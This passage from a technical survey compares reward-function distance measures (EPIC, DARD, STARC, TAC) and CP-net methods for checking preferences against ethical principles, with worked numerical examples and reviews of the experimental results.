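Here ‖R₁‖ measures the overall size of the true rewards. K is at least 1 and grows when the coverage distribution contains too few of the moves the two optimal policies make. Regret therefore goes to zero as the distance does, even in untested environments.

The bound is very loose as a numerical guarantee. With γ = 0.95, two returns can differ by at most 40 times the largest reward. If all rewards are about as large as the largest one, the bound improves on this limit only when the distance is below 1/8, even with K = 1. With 32 states, 4 actions and uniform coverage, K can be as high as 4,096, and the distance would then have to be below 1/32,768.

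The experiments are more encouraging. In one, a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues compared several learned reward functions with the true one, trained a policy on each, and then repeated the training in a maze with the wall moved. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward function | EPIC, coverage from random moves | EPIC, coverage from random and expert moves | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
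|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned functions, a small distance corresponded to a good policy in both mazes. Gleave and colleagues designed the last function to make the method fail. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where the reward is higher than at the goal. Random moves rarely reach that spot, so with coverage from random moves the function's distance from the true reward is smaller than any learned function's, yet the policy trained on it fails. With coverage from expert moves alone,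 its distance was 0.00005, the same as the estimate for the true reward compared with itself. The distance revealed the flaw only when coverage came from the mixture of random and expert moves.

### STARC and the objections to EPIC

EPIC evaluates reward functions on random combinations of states, including moves that can't happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that such moves are absent from the training data, so a learned reward function may give them meaningless values. It proposes DARD, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, which replaces the independently drawn states in EPIC's first step with states that can follow in the environment.

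Skalse and colleagues find this repair incomplete because one term of DARD's formula still uses impossible moves. In their counterexample, three states follow one another in a fixed cycle whatever the program does. Two reward functions give zero reward for the moves in the cycle and differ only on moves that can't happen. Every policy gets zero reward under both, but DARD gives them a positive distance. They add that no one has derived a regret bound for DARD.

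There are two objections to EPIC. The first is that its bound compares regret with the size of the rewards rather than with the range of returns that policies can achieve. Suppose two functions agree on large rewards for impossible moves but assign small, opposite rewards to possible ones. If the coverage distribution includes all moves, the large rewards dominate the correlation and the distance is close to zero, even though the functions rank all policies in opposite orders. The second objection is that the EPIC distance can be positive when two functions rank all policies identically, because it does not remove differences due to redistribution.

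Their own family of distances, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), also works in three steps:

1. Remove both shaping and redistribution. One way is to fix any policy, such as choosing actions at random, and let V(s) be its expected return from state s. Then replace R(s, a, s′) by the average of R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) over the next states S′ that can follow. The result is the extra return from taking action a once in state s and following the fixed policy afterwards.
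2. Divide all the values by their overall size, for instance the square root of the sum of their squares.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

A STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies the same way. Its guarantee covers every pair of policies, not just the optimal ones. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under R₁, and let d be the STARC distance. If R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

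J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d,

where U is a constant for the environment. There is also a lower bound of the same form with a smaller constant, which some pair of policies always reaches. A large distance therefore implies that a serious loss is possible, which EPIC does not guarantee.

The three actions illustrate both bounds. Let (3, 2, 0) be the true rewards and (2, 3, 0) the wrong ones. Optimising the wrong rewards means choosing y instead of x, which loses 1 out of a range of 3. The worst case is switching from x to a policy that chooses y two thirds of the time and z otherwise. Both policies return 2 per step under the wrong rewards, but the true return falls from 3 to 4/3, a loss of 56 per cent of the range. For true rewards (2.1, 2, 0) and wrong rewards (2, 2.1, 0), the worst-case loss is 9 per cent. The STARC distances for the two pairs, using the measure of size just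 mentioned, are 0.65 and 0.08, so the worst-case loss rises roughly in line with the distance.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that any other pseudometric with both bounds agrees with STARC up to constant factors. They call this essentially a complete answer to how to measure the distance between reward functions. That claim seems too strong, because the constants may be large and different STARC distances can order the same reward functions differently.

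To see how much the theory matters in practice, they generated small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions and compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC distance above. Using absolute values instead of squares raised the STARC correlation to 0.873. A poor choice of the same kind lowered the EPIC correlation from 0.778 to 0.052.

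STARC was less precise in a simulated robot arm with continuous states, where it had to be estimated from samples. The estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90 instead of 0, and the estimated distance to an opposite reward function was 1.71 instead of 2. The estimates put the tested functions in the right order, but a reader who saw only the 0.90 would conclude that two equivalent functions were very different.

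The choice between EPIC and STARC depends largely on what we know about the environment. STARC needs at least samples of which states follow which actions. Skalse and colleagues do not consider this a serious limitation, because a learning program can always collect such samples, using the new environment if the reward will apply there. But that doesn't help before anyone knows what the new environment is. EPIC was built for that case, and its success in the changed maze is evidence in its favour.

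### When the size of a disagreement should count

If a program is going to optimise the reward, the measure should account for the size of reward differences. Confusing x and y loses a third of the reward range in one example and a twentieth in the other, and a measure that counts the two mistakes equally omits this difference.

This argument assumes that the reward gaps are the right size. A learned reward function may score a forbidden action only 0.1 above a permitted one because its training data contained few violations. The small gap is then part of the error, so it isn't a reason to discount the error.

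Dividing by the overall size can also hide a disagreement. If z is a disaster that earns −100 instead of 0, the EPIC distance between (3, 2, −100) and (2, 3, −100) is 0.008, down from 0.33. The two functions still disagree about x and y by the same amount, and the Kendall distance is still one reversed pair out of three. If nobody would ever choose z, the comparison should leave it out.

Only rank should count when the numbers have no meaning beyond their order, as with most star ratings. Squaring a set of positive ratings keeps the order of the options but can change their correlation with another set. Rank is also enough if a system scores a fixed list of options and takes the best. Rank is often the only information available, because a person can say which of two behaviours is better but not by how much.

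### Scoring a reward function against a person's ranking

EPIC, DARD and STARC all need a second reward function to compare with, and a person's true reward function is rarely available. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, therefore compare a reward function directly with a person's ranking. The person ranks some *trajectories*, which are recorded runs of behaviour, or probability distributions over them. The reward function ranks the same items by expected return. The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, or TAC, is Kendall's tau-b, a correlation that allows for ties:

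TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that the reward function and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only by the reward function, and Y is the number tied only by the person. The result ranges from −1 to 1. If there are no ties, it equals 1 minus twice the share of pairs they rank in opposite ways.

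In their driving example, a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked has a return of 0 and a crash has a return of −50. A gamble with a 90 per cent chance of a safe trip and a 10 per cent chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably rather stay parked. The person and the reward function agree on the other five of the six pairs formed by these four options, so TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

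Without the gamble, TAC would be a perfect 1. Including it shows that the crash penalty is too small, since the penalty would have to be below −90 for the gamble to be worse than staying parked. A measure based only on rank can therefore detect errors in the size of rewards, as long as the person ranks some risky options.

TAC stays the same when a reward function is multiplied by a positive number or a constant is added to it. Potential-based shaping also leaves TAC unchanged, but only if the two items in each pair start from the same state or the same distribution of starting states, because shaping shifts each return by the potential of its starting state. The proof assumes that trajectories never end. In a run of 200 steps with γ = 0.99, the potential of the final state still has a weight of about 0.13, so shaping could reverse the order of a pair whose returns are close.

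### Does the coefficient help people design rewards?

Muslimani and colleagues tested TAC with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning. The task was set in a small grid world, where a creature must find food and water and spend as much time as possible without hunger. Participants repeatedly chose between two reward functions, using a ranking of 12 trajectories as a guide. They picked the one that produced better policies 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93 per cent of the time when they also saw the TAC of each. They rated their workload at 3.2 out of 7 without TAC and 2.0 with it.

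The test was easier than real reward design. The ranking came from the task's own score, the number of steps without hunger, rather than from a human expert, and the same score decided which reward function was better. TAC therefore gave participants a summary of the criterion behind the correct answers. The two reward functions also led to very different scores in 11 of the 12 pairs, with an average below 2 for the worse one and between 30 and 52 for the better one.

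Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave eleven practitioners the harder task of tuning the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. One of the researchers judged 148 pairs of video clips by eye. All participants saw the returns of both clips in each pair, and six also saw the TAC. The reward functions tuned by these six led to a landing on the target in 63 per cent of runs on average, compared with 20 per cent for the other five.

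The difference is statistically significant, but the groups are tiny. In a group of five, an average of 20 per cent with a standard error of 20 points means that one person succeeded almost always and the other four almost never. If one more person in that group had succeeded, the gap would have narrowed by about 20 points. Tuning was still laborious, taking an average of 44 adjustments with TAC and 50 without.

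The 2026 paper therefore trains reward functions to maximise TAC. Because TAC counts pairs, it changes in jumps and has no useful gradient for training. *Soft-TAC* replaces each agreement or disagreement with the smooth function tanh(α × the difference between the two returns), with a plus sign if the person prefers the first trajectory and a minus sign otherwise. As α grows, this approaches the count. In three standard tasks, the resulting reward functions did as well as or better than those trained with the usual cross-entropy loss. The paper also proves that a limited amount of labelling error leaves the best solution unchanged, but only in the limit of large α, where Soft-TAC again changes in jumps.

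### How many comparisons are enough

In the grid world, Muslimani and colleagues calculated the TAC of 54 reward functions from small sets of trajectories and from a set of 1,200. They then used Kendall's tau again to measure how closely the small sets' orderings of the reward functions matched the large set's. The average tau was 0.83 for 12 trajectories, 0.93 for 25 and 0.98 for 100. Ignoring ties, 0.83 means that about 9 per cent of the pairs of reward functions were ordered differently.

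*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) reports a less favourable result from a racing game. It tested whether TAC predicts which trained drivers the same judge will prefer, and found TAC reliable only above a certain number of preferences, as the earlier sampling bound would suggest. The main experiments had collected at most 40. With 40 independent random pairs, the share of reversed pairs may be off by up to 0.21 at 95 per cent confidence, and TAC by up to 0.43.

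TAC can also compare two reward functions. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses it to compare learned rewards with the built-in rewards of three simulated bodies. The paper's method scored highest on two of them, with 0.72 for a walker and 0.63 for a humanoid. For a running cheetah, it scored 0.60, while the best older method scored 0.88. If there are no ties, the last two scores correspond to 20 and 6 per cent of pairs being reversed.

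*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) measures disagreement between two people by their *discordance*, the share of trajectory pairs they rank differently. Each person's priorities are modeled as weights on several rewards, one for each value. The algorithm looks for clusters of people with low discordance between each member and the cluster's shared weights, and high discordance between clusters.

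### Reward models for language models

A reward model for a language model scores a response to a prompt. Training usually relies on comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, and the predicted preference depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 10 to every score for one prompt therefore doesn't change the predicted preferences. Shaping similarly shifts all returns from one starting state by the same amount.

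Correlating the scores of two such models across prompts can be misleading. Suppose the first model scores two responses to one prompt 1 and 0, and two responses to another prompt 11 and 10. The second model scores the same responses 0 and 1, and 10 and 11. The correlation over the four responses is 0.98, although the models disagree about which response is better for each prompt. Subtracting each model's average score for a prompt from its scores for that prompt changes the correlation to −1.

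Muslimani and colleagues did not include language models in their 2025 study, but their condition on starting states also applies here, so both responses in a pair should answer the same prompt. We can draw prompts at random, have both reward models score pairs of responses, and calculate the share of pairs they rank in opposite order. This is the right measure if a system generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. If the scores are used to train the language model further, the size of the score differences also matters, and the correlation between the two models' scores within each prompt is a useful second measure.

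## Using a distance to check preferences against ethical principles

Loreggia and colleagues proposed a procedure that uses their distance between CP-nets to check a person's preferences against ethical principles and to choose a decision.

### The procedure with two thresholds

Rossi and Mattei (2018), in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, describe the procedure, which has four steps:

1. Write the person's preferences as one CP-net and the ethical principles as another.
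2. Estimate the distance between the two nets with a fast approximation.
3. If the distance is within a *net threshold*, choose the outcome that the person likes best.
4. Otherwise, go down the person's ordering from the top and choose the first outcome that is close enough to what the principles favour. A separate *decision threshold* sets how close that has to be.

Step 3 lets preferences override ethical principles in some conflicts. The abstract of *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* is stricter and requires the principles to override the preferences when the two conflict. Rossi had earlier sketched a method closer to that rule. It merges the two CP-nets and gives priority to the moral one, so preferences matter only where they are consistent with the ethical theory.

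Suppose N1 represents the principles for a trip (train, hotel, June), and a traveller's net, N2, differs only in that she prefers the plane. Their normalised KTD is 0.375. This exceeds the net threshold of 0.3, so the program goes on to step 4 and compares her favourite trip with the top trip in N1. The two trips differ on one feature. She flies if the decision threshold allows one difference; otherwise she takes the train and keeps the hotel and June.

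Rossi and Mattei describe the decision threshold only in words, as a limit on the distances between decisions, and give no formula. Counting the features that differ is the simplest choice, but it can go badly wrong. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) shows how CP-nets can express duties that apply once someone has broken another duty. For example, people should keep their promises, and anyone who breaks a promise should apologise. If the promise is the parent of the apology, the net ranks the four outcomes as follows:

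1. Keep the promise and don't apologise.
2. Keep the promise and apologise needlessly.
3. Break the promise and apologise.
4. Break the promise and don't apologise.

The worst outcome, breaking the promise without apologising, differs from the best on one feature, while breaking it and apologising differs on two. Counting features would therefore make the apology increase the distance from the principles. It is safer to count the outcomes that the principles rank above a decision, which gives 2 with the apology and 3 without it. This count can be slow to compute when there are many features, because it requires dominance tests.

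Step 4 also treats the person's ordering as a list, although a CP-net leaves some pairs incomparable. Suppose the principles are still N1, but the traveller prefers the plane, the campsite and June, each regardless of the others. If the decision threshold allows one difference, she has to compromise on either transport or lodging. Her net doesn't rank these two options, so the choice of linear extension determines whether she flies to a hotel or takes the train to a campsite. That shouldn't be decided arbitrarily if the principles are mainly about emissions.

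### What the procedure costs the decision maker

Loreggia and colleagues report that in their experiments, conforming to the principles did not significantly reduce the quality of decisions as judged by the person's own preferences. How good this news is depends on the thresholds, as a simple calculation shows. Take two nets with ten two-valued features, no arrows and random preferences. Their best outcomes differ on five features on average. If every decision goes through step 4 and the distance between decisions is the number of differing features, the averages are:

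| Decision threshold | Features changed from the person's favourite | Features still different from the principles' favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 4.4 |

The two numbers in each row add up to five because the program settles every disagreement in favour of either the person or the principles. A loose threshold satisfies the person by leaving most of the disagreements with the principles in place. An evaluation should therefore report both numbers for the same thresholds. A small loss of quality would be impressive only if the decisions had also moved much closer to the principles.

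### A small distance with a different best choice

Even if the distance between the nets is known exactly, step 3 can approve a decision that violates the principles. Suppose a hospital describes treatment plans by ten two-valued features, one of which is whether the doctor asks for the patient's consent. Under the principles, asking is always better. A doctor agrees with the principles about the other nine features, and she also prefers to ask except when the treatment is standard, quick, cheap, painless and reversible. In both nets, treatments with these five properties are preferred.

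Consent has five parents in the doctor's net, so its table has 32 rows. Only one row differs from the principles, but it is the row that applies to the best plan. The doctor therefore recommends the treatment that is best under the principles, but without consent.

One row in the table of a feature with five parents determines 2^(10−1−5) = 16 swaps, out of 10 × 2^9 = 5,120. The swap share, which is the fraction of swaps that the nets rank differently, is 0.3 per cent. If the five parents and the other four features have no parents themselves, I-CPD is 0.002. The normalised KTD with p = 1/2 is 0.022. Of the 60,601 pairs that at least one net ranks, 16 are reversed and 2,641 are ranked by only one net. Any threshold on the distance between nets that allows minor differences would clear this doctor, who would then skip consent whenever the full range of plans was available.

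The swap share is so small for two reasons. The two orderings agree on nine of the ten features, which divides the share by 10. The 32 rows for consent also count equally, although the doctor will repeatedly face the situation in one of them and may never face most of the others. An average over all outcomes includes thousands of comparisons between plans that nobody would choose, but when every plan is available, the choice depends only on which plan ranks first.

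Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem. If consent depended on all nine other features, reversing the row that applies to the best plan would change which plan is best but alter only one of the 5,120 swaps. The threshold on the swap share would have to be below 1/5,120 to guarantee the same best outcome for all nets with ten features, and then only identical orderings would pass.

The opposite error is also possible. Suppose the principles have no arrows, and a person's ten features form a chain. She agrees with the principles about the first feature, and about each later feature if the one before it has the value the principles prefer. Otherwise she disagrees. The two nets then rank 45 per cent of the swaps in opposite ways but have the same best outcome.

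This second error is nearly harmless, because the program goes on to step 4 and accepts her favourite immediately. In the doctor's case, the program never reaches step 4, so it has no such safeguard. It would be better to apply the decision threshold to every decision, whatever the distance between the nets. But the doctor's plan differs from the best plan under the principles on only one feature, so this check would catch the difference only if the threshold allowed no difference on consent.

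### Checking the choices themselves

The most direct remedy is to compare the best outcomes of the two nets. In an acyclic net this takes one table look-up per feature, so it takes less computation than any of the approximations. The method of Boutilier and colleagues also works when circumstances have already fixed some features. We keep those values and look up the others.

This makes it easy to test many situations. We can fix any one of the nine features other than consent at either of its two values, which gives 18 situations. The doctor's best plan skips consent in 13 of them. She asks for consent only in the other five, where the treatment lacks one of the convenient properties. An auditor who looked at these 18 pairs of recommendations would find the problem at once.

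If we know how often each situation occurs, we can weight the comparison by frequency, much as the menu-based measures weight menus. Suppose each of the five convenient properties is available to nine patients in ten, independently of the others. All five are then available to 0.9^5, or 59 per cent, of patients, and the doctor treats these patients without consent. If every combination were equally likely, the figure would be 3 per cent. The nets of Alkhiri and Mouhoub already include constraints on which outcomes are possible, and a weighted measure would also account for how likely each outcome is. But it would give almost no weight to a rare situation, however serious the violation.

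Some principles should therefore be hard constraints. The hospital can remove every plan without consent and use the doctor's preferences to choose among the rest. The program takes the first permitted plan in a linear extension of her ordering, so she ranks no other permitted plan above it. Rossi (2017) similarly planned to combine constraints for basic ethical laws with prioritised principles that depend on the context. The distance would then apply only to principles that allow trade-offs.

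### Setting a threshold near the limits of accuracy

A net threshold can still be useful for deciding whose preferences to examine more closely. One way to set it is to have people who know the principles sort example nets into acceptable and unacceptable ones. We then compute each net's distance from the principles and put the threshold between the two groups. If the groups overlap, no threshold reproduces these judgements, and it would be better to change the measure than to choose a compromise threshold. Later checks have to use the same measure that was used to set the threshold, since a threshold chosen for KTD can be far too lenient for I-CPD.

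Because I-CPD only approximates KTD, we need a margin when we use it to enforce a KTD limit. On random nets with seven features, I-CPD was off by 0.037 on average. If the errors follow a bell curve around zero, I-CPD is too low by more than 0.08 in about one case in twenty. To enforce a KTD limit of 0.2, we would then accept only nets with an I-CPD below 0.12. This margin fails for two nets without arrows that disagree about one feature out of ten. Their I-CPD is 0.1, so they pass, but their KTD is 0.25. A margin taken from random nets is therefore safe only for nets that resemble them, and for nets without arrows we should use the exact formula.

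Sampling is better for estimates near the limit because we can reduce its error as far as we need. Suppose the limit is 0.2 and a sample of 738 ranked pairs gives 0.17. The true value may be from 0.12 to 0.22, so we can't yet tell whether the net passes. If 18,445 pairs give the same estimate, the range shrinks to between 0.16 and 0.18, and the net passes. If the range still includes the limit, it makes sense to treat the net as too far away. The program then continues to step 4, and a person whose favourite satisfies the principles loses nothing.

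The auditor should also fix the list of features before seeing anyone's preferences. For nets without arrows, adding ten features on which everyone agrees would lower an I-CPD of 0.1 to 0.05, even though the original disagreement would be just as serious. If the auditor uses O-CPD, the order of the features should be fixed in advance too.

None of this determines how much disagreement is tolerable. Rossi and Mattei describe a film recommender that learns a parent's limits from examples of films that are or aren't suitable for children. A parameter controls how far these limits outweigh the rewards for recommending popular films. Choosing its value, like choosing a threshold, requires a moral judgement. Rossi and Mattei ask who should decide the ethical boundaries, given that principles differ between cultures and change over time, but they leave the question open.

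### Whether ethical principles form an ordering

All of this assumes that someone can write the principles as an ordering of outcomes. Loreggia and colleagues (2017) argue that ethical principles have the same structure as preferences, since both set priorities among possible decisions. They conjecture that compact preference models can also represent ethics. CP-nets appeal to them because the tables need no numbers and can make a judgement depend on context. Studies of trolley dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by sacrificing one, have found that people's moral judgements depend on context.

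Duty-based ethics is the hardest case for this view because it sorts actions into permissible, impermissible and obligatory ones. An ordering shows which of two actions is better, but not where the impermissible ones begin. Loreggia and colleagues accept this and suggest hard constraints for such theories. An action is then permissible if it is one of several that satisfy all the constraints, obligatory if it is the only one, and impermissible if it violates any of them. They add that Kant's own criteria are far from a list of forbidden combinations of features, so each domain might need its own constraints.

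They also acknowledge that CP-nets cannot express every ordering, so a CP-net may only approximate the true ethical one. This matters for principles that forbid a few things and are neutral about the rest. Suppose the only rule for trips is that nobody may fly to a campsite in September. A CP-net with strict tables must still rank the two trips in each of the 12 swaps, including the 9 between permitted trips. Writing the rule as N1 puts the forbidden trip last, but also implies that trains are better than planes for every other trip. A traveller who prefers the plane except when camping in September follows the rule completely, because she never ranks the forbidden trip above the alternative in a swap. But she reverses 3 of N1's 12 swaps, so the swap share puts her at a distance of 0.25 from N1.

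If some table rows were left empty, the principles would not have to rank every pair, but KTD would still add p for every pair that only the person ranks. For an audit, it is better to count how many of the pairs ranked by the principles the person contradicts. This count is not a metric because it is not symmetric, but an audit is not a symmetric comparison either. The count also suits the distinction between weak permission, where no rule forbids an action, and strong permission, where a rule explicitly allows it. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* expresses both kinds in CP-nets. A person who does something that is only weakly permitted has not contradicted the principles, so the audit should not count it against her.

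In *Preferences and Ethical Priorities*, Rossi and Loreggia (2019) consider representing preferences and ethical principles in different formats. They suggest that a system might learn preferences from data and reason about ethics with logical rules, loosely following Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Without a shared format, we could not compare tables row by row, but we could still estimate a distance by sampling pairs of outcomes.

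### When people think a rule may be broken

Hard constraints have the opposite weakness from thresholds, because they allow no exceptions. *When is it acceptable to break the rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a ban on vehicles in a park. Read literally, the ban keeps out ambulances and wheelchairs but may let in drones. People handle such cases easily, and the researchers, who include Loreggia, Mattei and Rossi, set out to model how people do so.

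The study used the rule against cutting in line. Of 407 people recruited online in 2020, 301 passed the attention checks. Each of them imagined standing in line at a deli, outside a single bathroom or at airport security, and judged situations from a set of 25. In one, a customer eating soup at the deli drops his spoon and asks the cashier for a new one without waiting in line. Participants said whether this was acceptable. They also rated, from −50 to +50, how it would affect the person cutting in, various people in the line and the line as a whole, and answered a question about what would happen if everyone in this situation cut in line. Half of the participants gave the ratings first and half the judgements, so that the researchers could check whether the order mattered.

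To model the answers, Awad and colleagues extended CP-nets to *SEP-nets*, which have three kinds of variables:

- *Scenario variables* describe the situation, such as the place and the reason for cutting in. The net has no preferences about them.
- *Evaluation variables* estimate things like the benefit to the person cutting in and the harm to the others.
- *Preference variables* are the features of an ordinary CP-net, here only whether to allow the person to cut in.

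A preference can depend directly on the scenario, which models a quick application of a rule, or on the evaluations, which models a more deliberate judgement. SEP-nets never rank outcomes from different scenarios against each other, because the decision maker doesn't control the scenario.

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, summarise the same study and report how well several models predicted the yes-or-no answers:

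| Model | Correct predictions | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| SEP-net with tables | 78.7% | 22 ms |
| XGBoost (many combined decision trees) | 78.7% | 109 ms |
| Random forest | 76.5% | 303 ms |
| Support vector machine | 71.2% | 6,157 ms |

The 2024 article describes the SEP-net as outperforming its competitors, but its accuracy only equals that of XGBoost. Judging by the other published scores, always guessing the more common answer would have been right about 58 per cent of the time. The SEP-net clearly does better than that, and its tables are easier to inspect than hundreds of decision trees. But if the researchers did not keep all answers about a situation together when they split the data, the model was trained on other people's answers to the test situations. The result would then be weak evidence of how well it handles exceptions that nobody has thought of yet, which are the ones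 that cause trouble for fixed rules.

The study also doesn't show which exceptions are right. The model fills in its table with the most frequent answer in the training data, so a distance from that table would measure departure from majority opinion among these participants. Li (2026) notes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that philosophers increasingly question the assumption that preferences are concrete manifestations of values. That doubt applies here, since an answer to the spoon question may reflect a moral principle, habit or the wish to avoid an argument.

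Separating scenarios from choices is the most useful part of the work for measuring distance. With a single yes-or-no decision per scenario, the distance between a person and the principles is the share of scenarios in which the person's decision differs from the one the principles prescribe. Comparisons between hypothetical outcomes that nobody faces no longer dilute it. Awad and colleagues also asked participants to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely each situation was to occur on a given day. These ratings could serve as initial weights for the scenarios, though records of actual cases would be better if an auditor has them.
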